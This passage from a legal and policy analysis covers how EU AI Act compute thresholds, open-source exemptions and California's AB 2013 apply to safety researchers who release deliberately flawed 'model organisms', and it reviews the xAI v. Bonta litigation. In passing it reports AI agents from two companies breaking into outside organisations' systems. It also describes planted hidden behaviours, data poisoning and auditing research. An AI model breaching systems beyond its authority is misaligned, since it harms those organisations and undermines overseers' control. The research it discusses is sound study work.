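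| A research-only label or licence helps | Not much, and it can cost the model its open-source status | Yes, unless the risks are obvious |
| An open-source licence removes the duties | Some of them | No |

Losing the exemption also has much worse consequences for high-risk systems. A provider must plan risk management in advance and continue it for as long as the system exists, including after publication. It must also document design choices and measures against bias, and prepare backups and fail-safe plans. Few research groups could do this for a system whose main developer leaves after finishing a doctorate.

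The Act bans using prohibited systems as well as selling them. The bans cover some manipulative techniques and some forms of emotion recognition, which safety researchers have good reasons to study. Article 2(6) may protect a team that builds such a system solely for science, though Wernick and Meding expect courts to interpret it narrowly here. Testing a prohibited system that someone else built is riskier, because the researcher could be liable as a deployer. An auditor who examines a company's manipulative chatbot faces a legal risk that the maker of a flawed Qwen model does not, even if the auditor publishes only a paper.

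### Enforcement so far

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now restrict access to a model and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, says high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Legislators postponed the duties to these dates in an amending law that the Council of the EU approved in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Wernick and Meding's argument is strongest for these high-risk duties, which do not yet apply.

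Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. According to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission has separately pressed providers that had not published training data summaries. The Commission is therefore already enforcing the summary duty, though a request for information is a much milder step than a fine.

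No publicly known action targets a university or an independent researcher. The best-known cases involve OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during the summer. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office asked both companies for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

These cases could still affect academics because they test the research provisions. Lawyers told reporters that the research exemption may put testing beyond the Act's reach. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in OpenAI's incident, and argues that companies cannot assume unreleased models are outside the law. Soares quotes the Commission as saying that duties for the most advanced models apply "across the entire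 lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's simpler public statement that research before release is exempt.

The Commission now has a reason to read the exemptions narrowly, at least for large companies. It could do so without affecting academics, for instance by applying the narrow reading only to models with systemic risk. Wernick and Meding themselves do not want the exemptions to become a loophole for commercial developers.

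They also concede that research organisations are "an unlikely enforcement priority". They worry instead that universities' legal departments will err on the side of caution while the law is unclear, which could happen even if the Commission never contacts a researcher. They put the probability that the Act will influence research at possibly more than 50%, mainly because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, caused difficulties for medical research. This estimate is a judgement by analogy, and it is hard to use as evidence of a chilling effect because "influence" could mean anything from a cancelled release to an extra paragraph on a model's page. The figure also covers all AI research, including medical work that is much more likely to involve high-risk systems.

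Better guidance could remove much of the uncertainty. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the European Commission listed eleven sets of guidance it planned to develop in 2026. The list did not include the research exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8). In a separate paragraph, the Commission acknowledged that stakeholders wanted clearer guidance on these exemptions and promised to make it a priority, but gave no date. Interoperable Europe's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act through clear guidance* (2026) repeated the stakeholders' request on 30 January. As of early December, there is no sign that the guidelines have been published.

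The Commission's forthcoming guidelines may not clarify whether uploading a research model triggers the Act's duties. The Commission's announcement singled out pre-clinical research and the development of medicines and medical devices, where the main difficulty is separating science from product development. Wernick and Meding want the Commission to state when academic publication triggers the Act's duties and whether a research-only licence or disclaimer has any legal effect. They also ask that researchers who must comply get the same concessions as small companies, including simpler technical documentation.

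## The EU compute thresholds and what they mean for experiments

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the compute thresholds that keep most fine-tuned research models outside the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

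### How the thresholds work

As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. But a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model could qualify with less than 10²³.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

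The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider. The Commission considers that this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The new provider then has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and training data summary have to cover only the new data. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently exceed the one-third threshold and calls the test "primarily forward-looking".

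The test applies only to outsiders. As the law firm Orrick explains in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a company that keeps fine-tuning its own model is still working on the same model, however much compute it uses. It is less clear who the modifier is when a researcher fine-tunes through an API, as Betley and colleagues did with GPT-4o. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. OpenAI kept control of the GPT-4o weights, so the researchers are less likely to count as providers.

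Researchers often don't know how much compute a company used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it does not.

### A worked example

For some dense large language models, which use all their parameters on every token, the Commission accepts this approximation of training compute:

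C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training corrects it.

The open-weight model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code has 32 billion parameters. If their 6,000 examples averaged about 330 tokens each, the dataset contained roughly 2 million tokens, and one pass through it took:

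6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁶) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the developers trained the underlying Qwen2.5 series on 18 trillion tokens. The original compute was therefore:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A third of that is about 1.2 × 10²⁴, or three million times what the experiment used. The true threshold is higher, because Betley's team started from a coding version that had received further training. Even if the estimate of 330 tokens per example were ten times too low, the threshold would still be 300,000 times what the experiment used.

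The number of parameters appears in both calculations and cancels out, so for ordinary fine-tuning the rule is a comparison of token counts. A researcher would have to train a Qwen2.5 model on more than 6 trillion tokens to become a provider.

The Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware, which multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. In its example, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip runs at half its peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one H100 could do the insecure-code fine-tuning in about 13 minutes but would need 74 years to reach the one-third threshold.

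Larger collections of model organisms also fall well below the thresholds. If each of the 40,000 invented documents used to train an AuditBench model were 1,000 tokens long, training the 70-billion-parameter model on them would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Doing this for all 56 models would take less than 10²¹ FLOP, which is about a thirtieth of the stricter fallback threshold for a single model.

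The fallback does matter to anyone who wants to train on much more data. If Alibaba had not published its token count and nobody could estimate it, the threshold for the 32-billion-parameter model would fall from 1.2 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, or from 6 trillion tokens to about 170 billion. Better documentation by companies therefore helps researchers in a small but concrete way.

For ordinary general-purpose models, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates the parameters. For models with systemic risk, it also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, including discarded samples, unless the data is publicly accessible. It does not count failed experiments whose results the developer discards, evaluations, or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), so safety testing does not bring a model closer to a threshold.

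### When a small change matters

Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. Fine-tuning on the tiny insecure-code dataset changed GPT-4o's answers on subjects unrelated to code. Since the one-third figure is only indicative, a regulator could argue that removing the safeguards from a very capable open-weight model significantly changes its systemic risk, even if doing so takes an afternoon on one machine.

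The guidelines leave room for this argument because they require a case-by-case assessment. The European Commission's published answers to common questions leave less room, because the Commission writes there that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A researcher could reasonably rely on that statement, though it does not bind a court.

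Most model organisms would fall outside the systemic-risk rules on either reading. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most advanced models and significant for the EU market as a whole, and a 14-billion-parameter model that gives bad financial advice is far from meeting that definition. The remaining uncertainty mainly affects teams that study how to strip safeguards from the largest open-weight models. They have more reason than others to contact the AI Office before publishing weights.

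### Experiments that train from scratch

The one-third rule does not help researchers who pretrain their own models, because they have no original model to compare with. The 10²³ threshold applies to them instead, and some safety-relevant projects are near or above it.

O'Brien and colleagues trained the Deep Ignorance models, which have 6.9 billion parameters each, on about 550 billion tokens of filtered data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit, trained its OLMo 3 models on roughly 6 trillion tokens and published the data and code so that others could study the whole process. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre built Apertus in two sizes, each trained on 15 trillion tokens (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025).

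| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | About a quarter |
| OLMo 3, smaller | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ | 2.5 times |
| OLMo 3, larger | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 12 times |
| Apertus, smaller | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7 times |
| Apertus, larger | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 67 times |

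The figure for the larger Apertus model is the team's own estimate, and the others come from the formula. The formula would give 6.3 × 10²⁴ for that model, which differs from the team's estimate by much less than the 30% margin of error the Commission allows.

Deep Ignorance falls below the threshold partly because the Commission raised it. The consultation draft proposed 10²² FLOP, which these models exceed. In a footnote, the Commission explained that its examples below 10²³ FLOP were models trained purely for research by academic groups and research non-profits, and called them "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope". This is good evidence that the Commission does not want to regulate small academic models, whatever the Act's research exemptions turn out to cover.

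This protection is incomplete. Recital 98 of the Act suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose, and the Deep Ignorance models have nearly seven billion parameters. But one of the Commission's examples, a 3.8-billion-parameter language model with an estimated 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, also falls below the threshold.

A team planning a similar experiment can calculate its token limit in advance. A 6.9-billion-parameter model reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 2.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as Deep Ignorance used. Small companies now routinely train on more than 2.4 trillion tokens, so researchers who want their results to apply to current models may be tempted to exceed the threshold.

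Crossing the compute threshold matters only if the team also places the model on the market. The Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of this, but it is unsettled whether an academic upload is commercial. If a consortium releases the model, the coordinator is usually the provider.

### Article 53 and the open-source exemption

Article 53 sets out four documentation and copyright duties for providers of general-purpose models, and Article 54 adds one for providers outside the EU. The open-source exemption removes three of these five duties.

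| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Someone who passes the one-third mark |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office, on request | Exempt | Covers only the modification |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Covers only the modification |
| An authorised representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Exempt | Applies |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Covers only the new data |
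| A public training data summary | Applies | Covers only the new data |

The technical documentation is the longest of these. It describes the architecture, training process, data, compute and energy use, and the provider must keep it up to date, so the exemption removes much of the paperwork. The Commission still requires the copyright policy and the summary because an open licence reveals little about where the training data came from.

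To qualify for the exemption, a provider must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. It must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. The three-sentence page for Betley's open-weight model would not meet these conditions, since it has no licence and hardly any usage information. That has no legal consequence for a small fine-tune, but a team with a larger project could lose the exemption through the same omissions.

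The Commission allows exempt models to have reasonable security measures, such as checks on users' identities, as long as they do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. It treats collecting personal data in return for access as a form of payment unless the data is used only for the model's security. A team could therefore require identity checks for a dangerous model organism and keep the exemption, but could lose it by using the sign-up form to build a mailing list.

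Charging companies for access also counts as payment, even if academics get it for free. A researcher cannot always choose the licence. Alibaba released most Qwen2.5 sizes under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but it released the 3-billion-parameter model that Haseeb and Tahir used under a separate research licence.

Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They do not have to retrain the model, and if information about its training data is missing or disproportionately hard to recover, they can explain the gap in the summary. This makes it easier to keep older research models online.

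Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Those that don't must explain how they comply and can expect more requests for information. Formal technical standards would offer stronger legal protection, because providers that met them would be presumed to comply. But the European Parliament's researchers found that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

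### Apertus as a test case

Apertus is the best available example of a model that a public research institution designed to meet these duties. The exemption frees it from three of them, but its developers have published far more than the other two require. They released the weights, intermediate checkpoints, training code, evaluation tools and scripts for rebuilding the training data, all under permissive licences. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the developers took account of the Act's transparency duties as well as Swiss data protection and copyright law.

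For the updated Apertus 1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute (2026) completed the Commission's template for a public training data summary, last updated on 17 July. A single summary covers four models, a base and a chat version in each of two sizes. This is a useful precedent for safety researchers who release many closely related models, although the four Apertus models have more in common than the models in a collection with 14 different planted behaviours.

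The summary was probably the easy part, since the team had already documented its sources. Respecting copyright took more work. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away, and developers usually check it only when they collect a page. Hernández-Cano and colleagues instead applied the preferences that sites expressed in January 2025 to pages crawled since 2013. They checked the million English and million non-English domains that contributed the most text, except those that were no longer reachable.

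This removed an estimated 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. The team also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, and left out fine-tuning data whose licence was too restrictive. To stop the model from reciting its training text, they used a training method that ignores about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues do not report the staff time or legal fees that compliance required. The technical report names about 100 people, including two advisers from the Swiss law firm Vischer, who also wrote a separate legal assessment of training on other people's content. The main training run of the larger model took around 6 million GPU hours. Few safety groups have or need such resources, and a group that can afford to train a model of this size can probably also afford a lawyer. Compliance would be harder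 for a university team of perhaps five people training a 7-billion-parameter model just above the threshold, because it would face the same two duties. The team could reduce the work considerably by using datasets that the Apertus team has already filtered and published.

Apertus was also a safety experiment. Its developers added a small amount of synthetic text to the training data to study data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the data a model learns from. They also inserted passages from old books between 1 and 128 times to measure how much the model memorised. They published both datasets. Developers can therefore document flaws they deliberately plant in a publicly downloadable model, at least when the experiment does not depend on keeping the flaws secret.

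The larger Apertus model's training compute is about two-thirds of the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developers want to train bigger models. A model with about 111 billion parameters trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would reach the threshold. The public research project would then lose the open-source exemption and take on much the same risk assessment and security duties as OpenAI or Google.

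### Models withheld from EU users

Companies can also respond to EU law by not offering a model in the EU. In July 2024 Meta told the news site Axios that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, because European regulation was too unpredictable. Axios reported that Meta's concern was whether it could train on Europeans' posts under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until a year later.

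Meta put the exclusion into its terms when it released Llama 3.2 that September. The terms gave individuals living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal models, although Europeans could still use other firms' products that contained them. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had a similar exclusion, which applied to the whole family because all the Llama 4 models process images.

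A European researcher therefore has no licence to download such a model, fine-tune it or repeat an American team's experiment on it. The terms mention companies rather than universities, but they also exclude individuals living in the EU, which includes academics. The text-only Llama models remained available, including the one AuditBench is built on, and researchers who needed a model that can process images could use open-weight alternatives such as Alibaba's. The exclusion has probably harmed replication of particular results more than European safety research as a whole, though no study seems to have measured either effect.

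The Meta case is weak evidence about documentation mandates because the company's complaint was about using personal data, not describing it. But the Commission's guidelines do give developers a reason to exclude the EU, as Meta did. A developer that clearly excludes the EU from a model's distribution and use does not become its provider. If another company later builds the model into a product sold in the EU, that company becomes the provider instead.

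A small laboratory in the United States could therefore avoid the copyright policy and the summary by adding a sentence to its licence that excludes the EU. The laboratory would lose very little, but European colleagues would no longer have the right to use the model. These exclusions are easy to find on a hosting site, so researchers could count the licences that contain them and check whether the number has risen since enforcement began in August 2026.

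## California's training data law and its lack of a research exemption

California's AB 2013 has no research exemption and no minimum for compute, revenue or number of users, so a graduate student who uploads a small model organism may owe the same twelve-item disclosure as OpenAI. By comparison, fine-tuning Betley's insecure-code model would take one modern chip about 13 minutes, which is far below the EU's compute thresholds. Writing the California disclosure would probably take the student an afternoon, but the first major lawsuit over the law has so far not settled whether the student has to write one.

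### Who counts as a developer

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the law, a developer can be "a person, partnership, state or local government agency, or corporation", so a student can qualify as well as a company. A private university is normally a corporation, and a public one could count as a state agency.

Someone who modifies an existing system counts as a developer if the modification "materially changes its functionality or performance", and the definition expressly includes the results of fine-tuning. Most model organisms would meet this test.

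Free releases count because the duty applies "regardless of whether the terms of that use include compensation". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) analyses the June 2024 draft, which covered anyone who modified a system "for use by a third party for free or for a fee". The final law replaced third parties with "members of the public". This helps researchers a little, because sending a model to a named collaborator would have counted under the draft but probably does not under the final law.

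A student who uploads a model that gives bad medical advice to Hugging Face could argue that it is not "for use by members of the public", because it is meant for specialists to inspect and consumers would not want it. The law's history gives this argument some support. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), the bill's purpose was to let Californians make informed decisions about the AI systems they buy and use.

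The law's text probably covers a research model that is uploaded openly. The duty is not limited to consumer products, anyone in California can download the model, and running a model to study it is still using it. The law also lists two groups who are not members of the public, a company's affiliates and a hospital's medical staff. Courts often infer from such a list that the legislature meant to include everyone else, which would include fellow researchers. Research models do reach the public, as the flawed financial-advice model that Featherless offered to its customers shows. A researcher who approves each download request individually has a better argument that the law does not apply, but this slows reuse.

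A student who uploads a LoRA adapter might also argue that it is not a generative AI "system", because it cannot generate anything until someone loads it onto a base model. A cautious university lawyer would not rely on this defence, because the law counts an "update" to a system as a modification, and an adapter looks very much like an update.

The law clearly does not cover some safety research. The versions of GPT-4o that Betley's team fine-tuned did not trigger the documentation duty if only the team could use them. Training data and code are not an AI system, so a team could also avoid the duty by releasing only those and letting others train the model. Anyone could recreate a small adapter this way in minutes. This approach would work much less well for AuditBench, which has 56 models of 70 billion parameters each. Small differences in training settings could also produce a model that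 behaves differently from the one in the paper.

### The three exemptions

AB 2013 exempts systems whose sole purpose is operating aircraft in US airspace, and systems built for defence or national security that are available only to a federal entity. It also exempts systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure "security and integrity", the only exemption a safety researcher might plausibly use.

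AB 2013 takes its definition of "security and integrity" from California's privacy law but extends it beyond businesses to any developer or user. The definition covers the ability of networks to detect security incidents, and of businesses to resist "malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal actions" and protect people's physical safety. A model trained only to detect attacks by other AI systems might qualify for the exemption. A model organism fits the definition poorly because it contributes to security only indirectly, as a test case for inspection tools.

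The lack of a research exemption looks more like an oversight than a deliberate choice. The two committees' analyses list no university or research laboratory among the bill's supporters or opponents. The supporters included privacy groups, an artists' association and, by June, the California Labor Federation, while the opponents included banks, insurers and technology trade associations.

The industry coalition asked legislators to limit the bill to high-risk systems, which would have exempted most model organisms. It also objected that the definition of a developer was too broad and vague. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the definition was "broad, but not vague", because anyone who produces or substantially modifies a system through training has to describe the datasets they used.

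### A student's disclosure

Suppose a student fine-tunes an open-weight model on 7,000 harmful medical answers, tests it on 500 questions from a public benchmark and uploads the adapter. The table shows what the student might write for each required item. The times are rough guesses and assume the student has kept ordinary research notes.

| Required item | Draft answer | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | A commercial language model wrote the training examples. The test questions come from a public benchmark. | 5 |
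| How the data serves the system's purpose | The harmful answers teach the model a flaw for inspection tools to find. | 5 |
| Number of data points | About 7,000 training examples and 500 test questions. | 2 |
| Types of data points | English questions with short answers. | 2 |
| Copyright, trademark or patent | The training text is synthetic. Some benchmark questions may be under copyright. | 45 |
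| Purchased or licensed | Nothing bought. The benchmark has an open licence. | 15 |
| Personal information | None. The patients are invented. | 15 |
| Aggregate consumer information | None. | 2 |
| Cleaning or other processing, and its purpose | Removed duplicates, and answers that were correct by accident, to keep the flaw consistent. | 5 |
| Collection period | March 2026. | 2 |
| Date of first use | 2 April 2026. | 2 |
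| Synthetic data generation | Yes, for all the training examples. | 5 |

The total is an hour and three-quarters, nearly half of it spent on copyright. Reading the law and deciding where to post the answers might double that time the first time around. The developer must post the answers on "the developer's internet website" before the release. It is not clear that a Hugging Face page counts, but a student could copy the text to a personal or laboratory site in a few minutes.

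The benchmark appears in the table because AB 2013 defines training to include testing and validation. That definition is odd for safety research, where a team may train on one dataset and test on twenty. Each test set adds a few lines to the documentation and another licence to check.

The law requires developers to state only "whether" their datasets include protected data. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes an original text, so any large web crawl contains protected work. If a one-word answer is enough, a team that trained on web text can quickly write "yes," though this public admission could help a copyright plaintiff. A more detailed answer would be much harder, because nobody can list all the protected work in a crawl. The personal information item raises the same difficulty, since web text is full of names.

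The largest uncertainty is whether the student must also describe the base model's training data. Section 3111 first refers to data "used by the developer to train" the system, which suggests that the student has to describe only the 7,500 examples. It then requires a summary of the datasets "used in the development" of the system, which could include the 18 trillion tokens behind a Qwen2.5 model. The student could not provide most of the required items for that data. The Assembly committee's explanation supports the narrower reading, because it refers to the datasets that modifiers themselves used. The European Commission's guidelines settle this point explicitly for the EU, but in California the answer has to be inferred.

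Late changes to the bill also affect researchers. The June draft required developers to publish "sample values" from their data, which would have been a serious problem for anyone with hazardous training examples. The final law requires only a description of the types of data. The draft also required developers to describe any cleaning of the data, but under the final law they need only state whether they cleaned it and why. This saves developers some work, but researchers learn less about how companies filter dangerous material.

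AB 2013 covers systems released since 1 January 2022, so it may apply to models that researchers uploaded years before the law took effect. The June draft would have let developers of systems available before 2025 rely on information "reasonably available" to them, but the final law also dropped this clause. If a student trained a model in 2022 and has since left the university, the laboratory may find it easier to delete the model than to reconstruct where the data came from.

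### Enforcement and behaviour so far

AB 2013 sets no penalties and does not say who enforces it. The Assembly committee expected it to be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the attorney general and other public prosecutors seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, and a missing description of a research dataset is unlikely to cause such a loss.

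The Unfair Competition Law applies to business acts and practices, and a student's free upload may not count as one. An institute that releases many models for companies to build on faces more legal risk. If a court treated each of AuditBench's 56 models as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $140,000. A university lawyer might well worry about that, even though a prosecutor has little reason to bring such a case.

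There is no sign that anyone has enforced the law. *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, October 2026) still discusses enforcement as a possibility, and advises companies to work out whether they count as developers and to audit where their training data came from.

Some large companies have complied. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide to the law by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), links to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, posted a short statement as a precaution while challenging the law in court.

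No study seems to have examined whether universities, Ai2, EleutherAI or individual uploaders have posted AB 2013 statements, asked for guidance or withdrawn models. Betley's team released its open-weight model after the 2022 cut-off, but the model's three-sentence page has no such statement. The team may have posted one elsewhere or may not know about the law, but the law did not lead it to withdraw the model.

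Researchers could study this by searching model pages for references to AB 2013, counting how many older research models disappeared around 1 January 2026, and recording any reasons given.

The law could also affect researchers by changing how companies release models. Daily Journal's *California cracks open AI's black box* warns that the requirements may drive some companies to abandon open-source releases, which would make their models less transparent. However, a company that keeps its weights secret must still publish the training data summary if it offers the model to the public.

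### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have blocked enforcement while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court refused on 4 March 2026, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeals court scheduled oral argument for 18 November. The law remains in force unless a court blocks it.

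xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three constitutional arguments. The one about trade secrets matters least to academics, who usually want to publish their methods. xAI claims that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are valuable because competitors do not know them. It gives the example of legal data. Many developers would take court decisions from the courts' own websites, but one that also used Justia, a legal information site, might gain an advantage that rivals could copy once they knew. In xAI's view, forced publication destroys this property, and the Constitution requires the state to pay for it.

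The original bill required a description of each dataset, and the Assembly committee feared that competitors might combine harmless details to work out exactly what a developer had used. It therefore proposed a "high-level summary" of the datasets together. The change also helps researchers who run blind tests, because they can describe a batch of datasets in general terms, but it does not help researchers who want to know what is in a commercial model. According to CAIDP, Bernal found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win its trade secret claim.

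xAI's second argument is that the law compels speech. The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak, and courts are especially strict with laws that force people to convey particular content. xAI adds that the exemptions for security, aviation and defence favour some viewpoints over others. It also doubts that consumers would benefit, since tests of a finished model are more useful to them than a list of its ingredients.

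Bernal disagreed, according to extracts from the decision in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). The judge treated the disclosures as commercial speech, which has weaker protection, because they inform people about products they may choose to use. For example, someone might reasonably want to know whether a developer trained a model on certain medical data. California therefore has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

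The ruling favored the state, but Bernal wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" on its speech claim, though not a likelihood, and that further evidence might show the summaries to be of little use to consumers.

xAI's third argument, that the law is too vague, raises the questions a student would ask. The law does not define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI says it cannot tell whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. It also asks whether "yes" is a sufficient answer on copyright, and whether developers can explain the purpose of their data by saying that it makes the model more effective. The last question matters for blind tests too, because a detailed answer would reveal the planted flaw.

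Bernal replied that a precise list follows the phrase "high-level summary", and that xAI seemed to understand the word "dataset" when using it in its own complaint. The judge left two other questions open. The first was how data used in "training" differs from data used in "development", which needs more evidence about what legislators meant and how the industry uses the words. The second was whether developers have to make disclosures for systems that they license from others or optimise after someone else has built them. The judge did not decide this because xAI had not claimed to have any such systems. This second question matters most to researchers, because almost every model organism is someone else's system with further training.

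The reasoning on speech may give an academic a better case than xAI has. Bernal upheld the disclosures for now because they inform people about "actual or potential" commercial transactions. A student who gives away a deliberately flawed model is not offering a transaction, so a court might apply the stricter rules for non-commercial speech. California could answer that free models compete with paid ones and the public needs the same information about both. The student's argument is plausible, but testing it in court would cost far more than doing two hours of paperwork.

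### The researchers who support the law

Several groups that study AI or defend free speech filed amicus briefs (arguments from non-parties) in support of California. CAIDP and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) filed together with prominent AI researchers. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, each filed their own brief. Their support is good evidence that AI researchers don't generally see AB 2013 as a threat.

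The brief by CAIDP, IASEAI and the researchers makes the most direct scientific case. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports six problems that undisclosed training data can hide: personal information, copyrighted or illegal material, unrepresentative data, a poor match between the data and the model's intended use, feedback loops from synthetic data, and benchmark contamination, where the training data includes the questions used to test the model. The brief says "these problems cannot be reliably assessed from model outputs alone."

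Research on hidden behaviours supports this last claim. In Minder and colleagues' study, an auditor that could only chat with the models usually failed to find what they had learned. Access to the models' internal activity enabled the auditor to find it, but AB 2013 does not provide that access.

The law's twelve items also only partly match the six problems. Developers have to state whether their data includes personal information or copyrighted work, and whether they used synthetic data. They do not have to say whether a benchmark was in the training set, and a description such as "text from public websites" would not reveal it. A summary that names a dataset would be much more useful. The Assembly committee cites a Stanford study that identified 3,226 suspected entries of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public image dataset. Once researchers know that a dataset has such a problem,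 a list of sources can show which models may be affected. But the list would not have helped them discover the problem without access to the dataset itself.

CAIDP also argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against models that help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It adds that outsiders cannot tell whether a company has done this unless the company discloses its data. AB 2013 helps a little because developers have to say whether they processed their data and why, but a company could comply by writing that it had filtered harmful content, without telling researchers how much it removed.

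The duty may also make companies keep better records. The Senate committee quotes an article in the *Harvard Data Science Review* about companies that do not document their training data even internally, for fear of finding personal or copyrighted material. To publish a summary, a company needs someone who knows the data well enough to write it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) presents the law as a way to reduce large technology companies' control over information about their models. The institute wants courts to apply a relaxed standard to laws that require accurate information about commercial products. Its support is notable because the institute exists to defend free speech, the right xAI invokes, but that support is not evidence of how disclosure affects safety research.

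Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) has 28 other signatories. The best-known AI researcher among them is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and president of IASEAI, who signed as an individual. The brief compares the summaries to ingredient labels on food and argues that the burden is small. It notes that xAI, recently valued at $250 billion, has already made its disclosure and remains in business. The disclosure takes up no more than two pages of a longer safety document.

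Those two pages weaken the other half of LASST's case. LASST says in its brief that disclosure could help reveal abuse material, privacy violations and data linked to suicidal thoughts, but xAI describes its statement as "high-level" and "limited". If California accepts statements like this, companies can comply easily, but researchers will learn little. If it demands more, researchers would learn more about commercial models, but a small laboratory might have to meet the same standard.

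LASST does not consider that the law might bind researchers. It discusses the burden only on xAI and never mentions a student or university that releases a model. The Knight Institute's summary of its own brief refers to "large technology companies", and MLex's summary of the CAIDP brief covers only what assessors need to know. The omission is understandable, since xAI is the only plaintiff and its lawyers had no reason to raise academics' problems. The briefs therefore show what researchers hope to gain from other people's disclosures, but not whether they have thought about writing their own.

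A broad victory for xAI would free those researchers from the paperwork but could deprive them of much of the information that AI companies must disclose. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling could undo transparency laws across the United States, possibly including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Only legislators can add a research exemption, which would remove the paperwork without that risk.

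## Safe harbor proposals for independent AI researchers

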